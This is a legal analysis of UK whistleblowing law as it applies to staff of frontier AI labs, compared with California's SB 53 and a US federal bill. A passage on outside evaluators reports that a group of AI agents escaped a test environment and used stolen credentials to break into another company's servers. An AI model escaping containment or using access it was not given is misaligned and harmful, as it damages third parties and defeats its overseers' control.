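# Whether the UK Public Interest Disclosure Act protects AI lab whistleblowers

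## How the Act protects a whistleblower

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (the Act) is the main whistleblowing law of England, Wales and Scotland. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it followed scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s in which staff had often known that something was wrong but kept quiet for fear of the consequences. The Act added its rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, so section numbers such as 43B refer to that statute. In outline, a worker who reports certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to a permitted recipient can bring a claim against an employer that retaliates.

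The Act can protect an AI lab worker's safety disclosure even if it alleges nothing illegal, because danger to health or safety is a separate ground on the Act's list. In 2024 a group of AI company employees, some of them from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. LawAI, a legal research organisation, quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections are "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Because of the health or safety ground, that complaint only partly applies to British law. But the worker still has to pass several tests, and these are harder to pass for AI risks, which tend to be forecasts rather than events and which no British regulator has the specific job of policing.

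The Act matters to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general models, because they employ people in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. To be protected, a person must currently be a worker and must disclose information to a recipient the statute allows. They must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a listed failure. The government is consulting on changes to these rules until 8 January 2027, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026).

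### Who counts as a worker

Protection starts on the first day of the job and continues after the worker has left. It covers employees and people who contract to do work personally for a business that is not their own client or customer. Section 43K of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* extends this protection to agency staff and many trainees, and it treats whoever in practice sets the terms of an agency worker's work as the employer. An agency contractor working at an AI lab may therefore have a claim against the lab itself.

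It can take years to settle whether a whistleblower is legally a worker, before anyone looks at what they reported. The whistleblowing charity Protect gives the example of Ms Bates van Winkelhof, a law firm partner who lost her role after raising concerns about money laundering and bribery. She had to go to the Supreme Court in 2014 to establish that a partner in such a firm could be a worker.

The Act leaves many people unprotected. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, includes job applicants only for certain roles in the National Health Service. The Act therefore does not stop a lab from refusing to hire a researcher because she blew the whistle at a rival, although the rival would be liable if it punished her with a bad reference. The guidance also lists most self-employed people, volunteers and non-executive directors as unlikely to be protected.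 The self-employed are probably the largest of these groups at AI labs. A freelancer who tests models for dangerous behaviour for several labs looks much more like a business than a worker. Widening the definition of a worker is one of the ideas under consultation.

Protection also depends on where the whistleblower works. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally excluded anyone who ordinarily worked outside Great Britain. Parliament dropped that rule in 1999 without replacing it, so the courts had to develop a test. Since *Lawson v Serco* (2006) and *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), they have asked whether the employment has a strong enough connection with Great Britain and with British employment law. A researcher who lives in London and works from a lab's London office should pass easily, even if the parent company is American, but a colleague on the same team who lives and works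 in San Francisco normally would not. Northern Ireland has separate whistleblowing legislation.

### What the worker must disclose and believe

A disclosure can be a conversation, an email or a video, and it counts even if the recipient already knew the facts. It must convey information, but the courts have become more generous about what qualifies. Lewis Silkin notes that a seemingly bare allegation, such as that an employer is ignoring safety rules, may count as information when read in context.

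The law does not protect everything a worker does to support a disclosure. In one case an employee hacked into a computer system to prove that his warnings about its security were right, and the hacking did not count as part of a disclosure. An AI researcher who copies restricted files to support a warning runs a similar risk. The statute also withholds protection where the worker commits an offence by making the disclosure, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Acts, or where the information reached the worker through a request for legal advice and is still privileged.

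The worker's belief does not have to be correct. Someone who reports a colleague for theft and later learns that the colleague had permission to take the money can still have made a protected disclosure. But the belief must have objective grounds, and rumour is not enough.

Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The tribunal may consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious its effects are, whether it was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. Employment lawyers call this the *Chesterton* test. Most AI safety concerns should meet this test easily, since they involve large companies and harm to the public at large, but a quarrel about one researcher's share of computing time would not. The worker no longer has to act in good faith, though one who acts out of a grudge may lose up to 25 per cent of the compensation.

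The disclosure must then tend to show at least one of the matters listed in section 43B, which the statute calls relevant failures:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment
- deliberate concealment of information tending to show any of these

A disclosure about danger to health or safety, or damage to the environment, does not have to involve a breach of the law. Of the two, danger to health or safety is the stronger basis for an AI safety disclosure. Sexual harassment became a separate category on 6 April 2026. Before then, according to the government's factsheet on the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, a worker had to fit a report of harassment under an existing category such as danger to health and safety. Parliament named it separately to make the position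 clear, which suggests that the health and safety category is broad, but that a worker who relies on it for something unusual can't be sure it protects her.

The failure may be past, present or likely in the future. Lewis Silkin says a future failure must be "more probable than not". That test is hard to meet when the worry is a small chance of enormous harm, as it often is with AI.

The Act also helps staff of international companies, because the failure need not be the employer's own and can happen anywhere, whichever country's law applies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, sets out the incident-reporting and risk-management duties that California and the European Union now place on frontier developers. A London employee who reasonably believes that her company is breaking one of those duties can rely on the legal obligation heading, although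 no British statute contains the duty.

### Who may receive the disclosure

A disclosure that meets the tests above is a qualifying disclosure. It becomes a protected disclosure only if the worker makes it to the right recipient, and the worker has to show more the further removed the recipient is from the employer.

Telling the employer is easiest. Section 43C adds no further condition. Where the failure is mainly the responsibility of some other organisation, the worker may tell that organisation instead, so an employee of an outside testing firm who finds a danger in a lab's model could take it straight to the lab. A report through a procedure that the employer has authorised, such as an external hotline, counts as a report to the employer. Section 43D is equally undemanding about lawyers: the worker need only make the disclosure in the course of obtaining legal advice. (Section 43E also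 lets staff of certain public bodies go to a minister, which is no use to employees of a private lab.)

Section 43F covers disclosures to prescribed persons, which are regulators and other bodies that the government has named by order, each for particular subjects. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, takes reports of financial crime. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the body's remit, and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true. This is a stricter test than believing that the information "tends to show" a danger. The section also applies only if some body has the right remit, which for AI is far from obvious.

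For journalists, campaign groups or the public at large, the worker needs section 43G, and the conditions pile up. She must reasonably believe that what she discloses is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. In addition, one of the following must hold:

- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she goes to it or to a prescribed person
- no prescribed person exists for the failure, and she reasonably believes that the employer would be likely to conceal or destroy evidence if she told it
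- she has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or to a prescribed person

Even then, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal weighs the identity of the recipient, the seriousness of the failure, whether it is continuing or likely to recur, and whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidence the employer owes to someone else, such as a customer. If she has already raised the matter, the tribunal also considers the response and whether she followed the employer's procedure. In practice, a lab employee who wants to speak publicly is much safer if she has first raised the concern internally, in writing, and waited for a reply.

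Section 43H relaxes some of these requirements for failures "of an exceptionally serious nature". The worker can skip the three alternatives above and disclose outside the lab immediately. She must still believe the information is substantially true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably, particularly in whom she tells. A newspaper is probably easier to defend than a competitor. The statute does not define "exceptionally serious", so tribunals decide case by case. A model that could help to cause mass casualties seems to be the kind of case the section is meant for, but the worker would risk her career if a tribunal disagreed.

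### Contracts that forbid disclosure

AI companies' contracts may include confidentiality terms or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids current or former staff from criticising the company. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any such term void "in so far as" it would stop a worker making a protected disclosure. The section covers both employment contracts and settlement agreements, so a lab cannot enforce a promise not to make protected disclosures, even if it gave the worker a severance payment in return.

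The words "in so far as" mean that the clause is void only where it would prevent a protected disclosure, and the rest survives. A former employee who posts the criticism that her old company has stopped caring about safety is still bound by the clause unless her post conveys information that meets every test above. So is someone who takes solid evidence of danger to a journalist without satisfying section 43G or 43H. A worker cannot get a ruling beforehand. According to *Whistleblowing*, the government's guidance for prescribed persons, only an employment tribunal can determine whether a complaint is a whistleblowing disclosure. She therefore has to guess whether she is protected, and the lab's lawyers may well disagree.

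Section 43J covers agreements "between a worker and his employer". For staff paid partly in shares, it is also unclear whether this wording covers a share agreement with an American parent company when the employer is a British subsidiary. The law firm CMS, in *Discrimination and harassment changes*, expects a separate ban on non-disclosure agreements to take effect in 2027, but that ban concerns harassment and discrimination and will not help with AI safety.

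### What a worker can claim

A whistleblower can use these protections only by bringing a claim after the employer has retaliated. The Act does not require workers to get a lab's permission before speaking, but it does not stop the lab from dismissing them for it. Employers also have no legal duty to act on a whistleblowing disclosure.

A worker who suffers retaliation short of dismissal can claim for detriment under section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Detriment covers any disadvantage imposed because of a protected disclosure, from a poor appraisal to exclusion from a project. The Act also covers retaliation by co-workers, who can be personally liable. The employer is liable for their retaliation too, even if it didn't know about it, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

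An employee who is dismissed claims under section 103A instead. The dismissal is automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or principal reason for it. No minimum length of service applies. The principal reason can be hard to establish because a lab will rarely admit to dismissing someone for raising a safety concern. It is more likely to cite a breach of confidentiality or a breakdown of trust, and if the tribunal accepts that as the principal reason, the claim fails.

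Compensation is uncapped in both kinds of claim, which matters for AI lab staff with large salaries and share awards. A detriment award can include a sum for injury to feelings. A dismissed employee can also ask for the job back, or apply for interim relief, an order that keeps the salary running until the final hearing. The employee must apply for interim relief within seven days of the dismissal, which leaves little time to find a lawyer and prepare a case, and must persuade the tribunal that the claim has a good prospect of success. Lewis Silkin describes interim relief as rarely used.

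A worker now has six months to bring the main claim if the dismissal or other act took place on or after 1 October 2026, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. For earlier events the limit remains three months, though tribunals have some power to extend it.

Ordinary unfair dismissal law will soon be more useful too. For dismissals from 1 January 2027, the qualifying period falls from two years to six months and the cap on compensation is removed, according to a union circular, CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026). A lab employee with six months' service can then seek full compensation for an unfair dismissal without proving that she made a protected disclosure. Newer staff and anyone who needs interim relief will still be better off with a whistleblowing claim.

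Whichever claim she brings, she may wait a long time for a result. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reported that new claims had risen by 28 per cent while the number that tribunals disposed of had fallen by 6 per cent. The tribunal will rule on how the employer treated her, not on whether the model was safe. However, she can tick a box on the claim form to have her allegations passed to a prescribed person, if there is one for the subject.

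## Whether disclosures about AI risks qualify

Much of what worries researchers at AI labs has not happened yet, and no British law forbids it. A worker with such a concern will usually have to rely on section 43B(1)(d) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which covers past, present or "likely" danger to the health or safety of "any individual".

"Any individual" includes people who have nothing to do with the employer. *Whistleblowing and interim relief* (Wilson, 2026) describes the claim of Brandon Duffy, a hotel worker who says he warned his manager that open fire escape doors put guests as well as staff at risk. The phrase would also cover members of the public whom someone might harm with a released model.

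### A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe

Suppose an engineer in a London office tests whether a new model can help people make biological weapons. She estimates from the results that, each year after the model is made public, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will use it to cause mass casualties. She tells her manager, who takes her off the project.

The engineer's difficulty is the word "likely". The leading case is *Kraus v Penna plc* (2003), in which a consultant had warned a client company that its redundancy plans could breach employment law. CaseMine's commentary, *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*, traces the definition of "likely" to a 1984 case, *Bailey v Rolls Royce*, where it meant "probable" or "more probable than not". If the engineer has to show that mass casualties are more probable than not, a 2 per cent annual risk falls far short. The section sets no time limit, so she could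 argue that the risk accumulates over the years, but a tribunal is unlikely to accept this. At a constant 2 per cent a year, the cumulative probability would not pass one half until the thirty-fifth year, and the lab will probably replace the model long before then.

*Kraus* may not settle her case, however, because it concerned a breach of a legal obligation. The health or safety heading requires that someone is likely to be "endangered", which could mean that someone will probably come to harm, or only that someone will probably be exposed to danger. If exposure is enough, the engineer can accept the *Kraus* definition of "likely" and apply it to the exposure instead of the harm. She then has to show that the lab will probably release the model, and that a 2 per cent yearly chance of mass casualties is a danger. If the lab has already released it, she only has to forecast the danger itself.

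Reading "endangered" as "exposed to danger" fits the words better. The section also covers people whose safety "has been" endangered, which can naturally describe people who escaped unhurt. For example, an open fire door endangers hotel guests even when a fire that night is very unlikely.

A lab would reply that almost everything carries some risk, so this reading would leave the heading without a limit. That is a fair point about tiny risks, but the engineer's estimate of 2 per cent a year, or 1 in 50, is very high by the standards of safety regulation. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be treated as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

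A better argument for the lab comes from section 100(1)(c) of the same statute, which protects employees who tell their employer about circumstances at work that they reasonably believe are "harmful or potentially harmful" to health or safety. Parliament could have used similar words in section 43B if it had meant to cover potential harm there, but it wrote "likely" instead.

No court appears to have decided between the two readings. Duffy's appeal was about how tribunals should assess the evidence when a worker applies for interim relief. The *Kraus* definition is also open to challenge, because in *SCA Packaging v Boyle*, a 2009 disability case, the House of Lords held that "likely" meant "could well happen". A 2 per cent chance might fail that test too. A tribunal would probably prefer the exposure reading, but the engineer would be relying on an untested argument.

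She should therefore also plead section 100(1)(c), because its phrase "potentially harmful" describes her concern much better. But that section protects only employees who tell their employer. It also applies only if the workplace has no safety representative or committee, or if it was not reasonably practicable to raise the matter through them.

### Facts and expert judgement

Whichever reading a tribunal adopts, the engineer must have disclosed facts. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough factual content and specificity to be capable of showing a listed failure. The court gave the example of a hospital worker who tells a manager that the hospital is not complying with health and safety requirements, which is too vague on its own. If the worker says it while pointing at needles left around a ward, the context supplies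 the facts.

The engineer's disclosure would be weak if it said "this model is not safe to release". Reporting that the model gave usable instructions in 30 of 200 attempts with the safety filters on would be much stronger. Those results describe what the model already does, so the disclosure would also depend less on the meaning of "likely".

A worker who reports a risk without explaining it may not be protected, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Mrs L Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026) shows. Mrs Capeling had complained that her employer lacked written contracts with some contractors and that this endangered patients. According to the payroll company Moorepay, she lost because she had only asserted a risk, without the factual detail needed for it to count as information. The tribunal also found that someone in her senior role could not reasonably have believed that missing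 contracts endangered patients.

The second finding is important for AI labs because the people most likely to raise an alarm there are specialists. A tribunal would ask whether someone with the engineer's knowledge could reasonably hold her belief. Her test results may be solid, but estimating a yearly probability of mass casualties from them takes a lot of judgement, and the lab could easily find experts who would put the figure far lower. She needs to be able to explain her reasoning, preferably from notes she made at the time, but she does not have to prove those experts wrong.

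A lab may also try to end the case before a tribunal hears any evidence. In *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes*, the employer applied to strike out Dr Armes's claims, arguing that his reports could not qualify under section 43B or section 100(1)(c). The employment judge refused, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that the judge had made an error of law.

### A lab that breaks its own safety framework

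Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply before releasing a model. Suppose a policy researcher in London finds that her lab released a model without running tests it had promised in its framework. She has no estimate of the danger. Her complaint is that the lab did not do what it promised, so the natural category of qualifying disclosure is breach of a legal obligation.

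British law does not require a lab to follow its own safety framework, which is a serious problem for a worker who discloses that the lab has broken it. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), a broker had objected to a director's use of her computer login to deal with clients. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker must have some legal obligation in mind, even if she cannot identify it precisely. It said that conduct can be "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance" without breaking the law, and a voluntary safety framework looks very much like guidance.

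A whistleblower may be mistaken about the law, provided the mistake is reasonable. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer had reported another teacher's remarks to students as incitement to religious hatred, which was not yet a crime. The Court of Appeal held that his reasonable belief was enough. It overruled the part of *Kraus* that required the legal obligation to exist, but did not change the definition of "likely". A software engineer who wrongly assumes that British law makes safety frameworks binding might benefit from *Babula*, but an AI policy researcher would find it harder to argue that the same mistake was reasonable.

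The researcher has a better argument under foreign law, because section 43B(2) lets her rely on a duty that arises abroad. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* dates to the beginning of 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. She can therefore report the skipped tests to her manager in London as a breach of Californian law.

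The Californian duty may bind the American parent rather than the British company that employs her. That does not defeat her claim, since the failure need not be her employer's, but she should be clear about whose failure she is reporting. She must also have the duty in mind when she makes the disclosure. If she complains only that the lab has behaved irresponsibly, and first learns of the Californian law from her solicitor after she is dismissed, this part of her claim is likely to fail under *Eiger*.

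British law may also impose a legal obligation. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as reasonably practicable, they do not expose the public to risks to health or safety. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough, and the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The researcher could argue that the lab exposed the public to a risk when it skipped tests that it had treated as practicable in its own framework.

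The engineer with the 2 per cent estimate could also use section 3, which would largely avoid her difficulty with "likely". She would have to believe that a breach of the duty was more probable than not, whatever the odds of mass casualties. No court seems to have applied section 3 to the release of an AI model, and a lab would certainly dispute that the duty applied. But after *Babula* she would need only a reasonable belief that it did.

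A worker who discloses an AI risk should name the relevant legal duty in writing. In the Employment Tribunal case *Mr J Glass v Crest Nicholson Operations Ltd*, the claimant said he had told a manager that long working hours breached the company's duty of care, but he could not recall whether he had mentioned the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 or the company's stress policy.

### No prescribed person for frontier AI

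If both women told their managers and the lab ignored them, they would normally go to a prescribed person next. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* lists dozens of these bodies, including the Bank of England, but none has a specific remit over AI. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* found no prescribed person for the technology sector as a whole.

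The government amended the list this year. UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026) gives 2 June as the date the change was due to take effect. The private security regulator, the SIA (2026), and the solicitors' regulator, the SRA, joined the list, but neither deals with AI. The amendment also changed some existing remits, according to an official update note copied by govukdiff, a site that tracks edits to government web pages. The table shows the most relevant remits before the amendment, so a worker should check the current entry before relying on one.

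| Body | What workers may report to it | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Dangers to workers, or to the public from work activities, in the industries it polices | Broad subject, but it does not police most offices |
| Local authorities that enforce health and safety law | Matters that may affect the health or safety of workers, or of the public as a result of people's work | Closest fit on paper |
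| Information Commissioner | Breaches of data protection and freedom of information law | Misuse or leaks of personal data |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, among other subjects | Some chatbots and search tools once they are public |
| Secretary of State for Health and Social Care | Protection of the public in England from disease and other dangers to health | Possibly biological risks |
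| Members of Parliament | Any matter on the list | Anything that another entry covers |

The Order does not list the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI for the government and is the obvious place to take a warning about a frontier model. The Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it has no regulatory power. A worker cannot get round this by writing to the minister in charge, because the Secretary of State for science and technology is not among the five the Order names. An engineer who emails her results to the Institute is therefore protected only if she has the lab's authorisation or meets the much stricter conditions for wider disclosure.

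The health and safety entries are more promising than they first look, because the one for local authorities covers matters that "may affect" public safety. The argument about "likely" therefore doesn't arise when deciding whether a disclosure falls within the authority's remit. Under regulations made in 1998, local authorities rather than the Health and Safety Executive generally enforce health and safety law in offices. The right legal recipient for a warning about AI-enabled biological weapons may therefore be the environmental health department of a London borough, though it is hard to see how that department would act on it.

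An MP is probably a better choice. The government's published list, *Whistleblowing*, refers to "your MP", but the Order covers any member of the House of Commons. Because MPs may receive any matter on the list, the engineer would not need to work out whether the council or the Health and Safety Executive was responsible. But if no other entry covers a risk, an MP is not a prescribed person for it either. The researcher reporting the broken framework might have this problem, unless she could present the breach as a danger to the public or as harm to consumers, which is a matter for the Competition and Markets Authority.

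Section 43F's "substantially true" requirement is hard to apply to a forecast, so the engineer would be safest reporting the test results as fact and the 2 per cent figure as her own estimate.

The breadth of the health and safety entries could count against a worker who goes to the press. One route to wider disclosure under section 43G is open only if no prescribed person exists for the failure. The worker would argue that nobody regulates frontier AI, but the lab could answer that the local council is a prescribed person for the failure.

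### Talking to an outside evaluator

Labs increasingly let outside organisations examine their models, and a researcher may find it natural to raise a concern with those organisations. A dispute at OpenAI this autumn shows that this can be risky. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust".

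OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate an incident in July. A group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

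Suppose the same thing happened to an employee in a London office. A tribunal would first need to know what she had told the evaluator. Details of how agents broke into another company's servers could well tend to show a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. Routine answers to technical questions might not tend to show anything on the list, and the Act would then not protect them, however helpful they were. In the real dispute, OpenAI had not disclosed what information was shared, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

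If the evaluator's disclosure qualified, her best argument would be section 43C(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which covers disclosures made through procedures that the employer has authorised. The rule is most obviously useful for external hotlines, but its wording is not limited to them. If the lab had hired her and assigned her to answer its questions, she could plausibly argue that this was an authorised procedure. She would not then need to satisfy section 43G.

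The lab would say that the employee had departed from the procedure. OpenAI said, according to Bot Mutiny, that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A tribunal would want to see the lab's agreement with the evaluator, the employee's instructions and what her colleagues normally sent. Permission to discuss one incident by video call would not necessarily allow her to send documents about another. If the rules were vague, or managers had long tolerated informal contact, she would have a much stronger case.

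If she could not rely on section 43C(2), she would need section 43G. She might qualify because she had already raised the matter with the lab, or reasonably feared punishment if she did. It would not be enough that the lab already knew about the incident from someone else. The disclosure would also have to be reasonable, which would be easier to show for an evaluator than for a newspaper because the evaluator has relevant expertise and the lab has already trusted it with sensitive material. It would help if she had removed confidential details first, as the researchers' letter said Balesni had done.

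An employee who made a protected disclosure could still lose if the tribunal finds that she was dismissed for another reason. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a bank had dismissed an auditor for the way she criticised a colleague rather than for her protected disclosures about the same matter. A lab that objected to how the employee spoke to an evaluator would rely on that case. She would have to persuade the tribunal that the objection was a pretext, for instance by showing that colleagues who shared similar material without raising concerns had kept their jobs.

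## How US proposals and laws compare

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names.

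The letter followed a row over OpenAI's exit contracts. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the agreement would have stopped former staff from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

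The signatories complained that whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, but they asked AI companies to commit to four principles rather than asking legislators for a new statute. A company that broke these commitments would mainly have risked bad publicity, unless it had also written them into its contracts.

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called on companies to give up any agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* already makes gagging terms void, but only so far as they would block a protected disclosure. The letter would protect much more criticism than the Act does. One signatory, William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defined a risk-related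 concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or "could cause harm in the future". An engineer who estimates a 2 per cent yearly chance of mass casualties clearly has such a concern, but under the Act she must first argue about the meaning of "likely".

The letter also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. The Act does not require employers to set up any reporting channel. But if a lab adopted this principle voluntarily, section 43C(2) would treat a report through the authorised procedure as a report to the employer. A London worker could then take her concern to the expert organisation without meeting the stricter conditions for wider disclosure. Anonymity would put her at a disadvantage if the lab later dismissed her, because she would have to prove that it knew or suspected she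 was the source.

Another principle was that companies should let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. The Act gives no such general freedom to criticise. However, it has no blanket exception for trade secrets, so a worker can include them in a report to her manager or a prescribed person if she needs to. Giving them to a newspaper would make it harder to show that she had acted reasonably.

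Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, but said staff should be free to go public until one exists. Section 43G of the British statute is similar in that a worker who has already told her employer may be able to go to the press if she meets the section's other conditions. But the lack of an anonymous channel would not be enough to excuse going to a newspaper first.

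### California's older rule and SB 53

The letter's complaint about illegality applied much better to American law than to British law, which already covered danger to health or safety. Britain has had a general whistleblowing statute since 1998, whereas Congress has usually legislated for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the example of nuclear energy, which got its own protections in 1978. AI has no equivalent federal statute, so workers in the industry depend mainly on state law.

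In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, the main rule is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within the company. LawAI describes a case very like the engineer's, in which an employee's safety tests show that a model can give extremely effective help with making biological weapons, but the company releases it anyway. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports the release only if it breaks a law.

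California partly filled this gap in September 2025 by enacting SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a breach of the state's frontier AI rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

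A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
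- evade the control of its developer or user

The engineer's disclosure would probably qualify, because biological weapons are on the list and a 2 per cent yearly chance of mass casualties is arguably both foreseeable and material. Under SB 53, therefore, the harm must be enormous but need not be probable. Under the British health or safety heading, danger to one person is enough, but a tribunal may require the danger to be more likely than not.

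The employee may tell a manager, another covered employee with power to investigate, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. The list does not include journalists, independent evaluators or California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 makes that office responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who wants to warn the office of a danger that breaks no law would be safer telling the Attorney General instead.

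SB 53 is stronger on contracts and procedure. It bars frontier developers from adopting a contract term that prevents a covered disclosure, while the British rule only makes such a term unenforceable. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates and report to their directors every quarter. This is close to the letter's proposal, except that the channel does not lead to an outside expert body.

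The burden of proof also favours the employee. She need only show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A British dismissal claim fails unless the disclosure was the only or principal reason for the dismissal. A lab that objected to how an employee raised her concern would therefore find it harder to win in California.

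Critics mostly object that SB 53 covers too little. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on OnLabor, argues that it is unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, and repeats another critic's point that contractors and external auditors are left out. He also notes that a report about chatbots contributing to users' psychotic episodes would probably not meet the catastrophic threshold. The British Act would be more useful there, because it covers dangers to health, including harm to a single user's mental health. LawAI made a similar criticism of an earlier draft, using the example of a model that gives excellent advice on bombing people with conventional explosives, which the final text doesn't cover either.

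Employees outside the safety teams have some protection, because SB 53 expressly preserves their right under section 1102.5 to report breaches of the new rules. For example, a policy researcher in San Francisco who finds that her lab skipped tests promised in its framework can report a breach of law even if she is not a covered employee.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would protect far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, and the House version is H.R.3460. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it is not limited to frontier labs. The freelance model tester, whom the British Act probably leaves out, would have a claim.

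A worker could report any of three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

A reasonable belief is enough. National security and theft have no direct counterpart on the British list, so a London worker with either concern would have to connect it to a crime, another legal breach or a danger to someone's health.

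The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and managers and colleagues with power to act. As in California, they do not include the press.

The bill's rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered" by any contract, including one that would send the dispute to arbitration. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, following the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which sets a 90-day limit. She could take the case to a federal court and a jury if there was no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill allows up to six years for the court action in most cases, against six months for a British claim, but the 90-day limit on the initial complaint makes this less generous.

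### Would an uncertain danger be "specific"?

LawAI judges the bill favourably, mainly because the bill protects warnings about danger even when nobody has broken the law. The bill might not protect the engineer, because a danger that depends on a forecast may not count as "specific".

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal government employees. In *Chambers v Department of the Interior* (2008), a police chief warned that staff shortages were making a road near Washington more dangerous. The appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" would not qualify.

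The engineer cannot say who would misuse the model, where or when, and a lab would call her 2 per cent figure speculative. Her best reply would be that she has specific test results, even if she cannot describe a specific attack. She could also rely on the bill's reference to dangers that AI "may pose". One advantage for her is that the severity of the harm counts under the American test. If "likely" in the British statute means "more probable than not", a tribunal cannot accept a lower probability, however severe the possible harm.

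Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic about the test. They correctly point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, and they think the standard suits uncertain AI risks better than SB 53 does. Chambers won when her case returned to the appeals court in 2010, but she could point to a rise in traffic accidents, and the engineer has no comparable record of harm.

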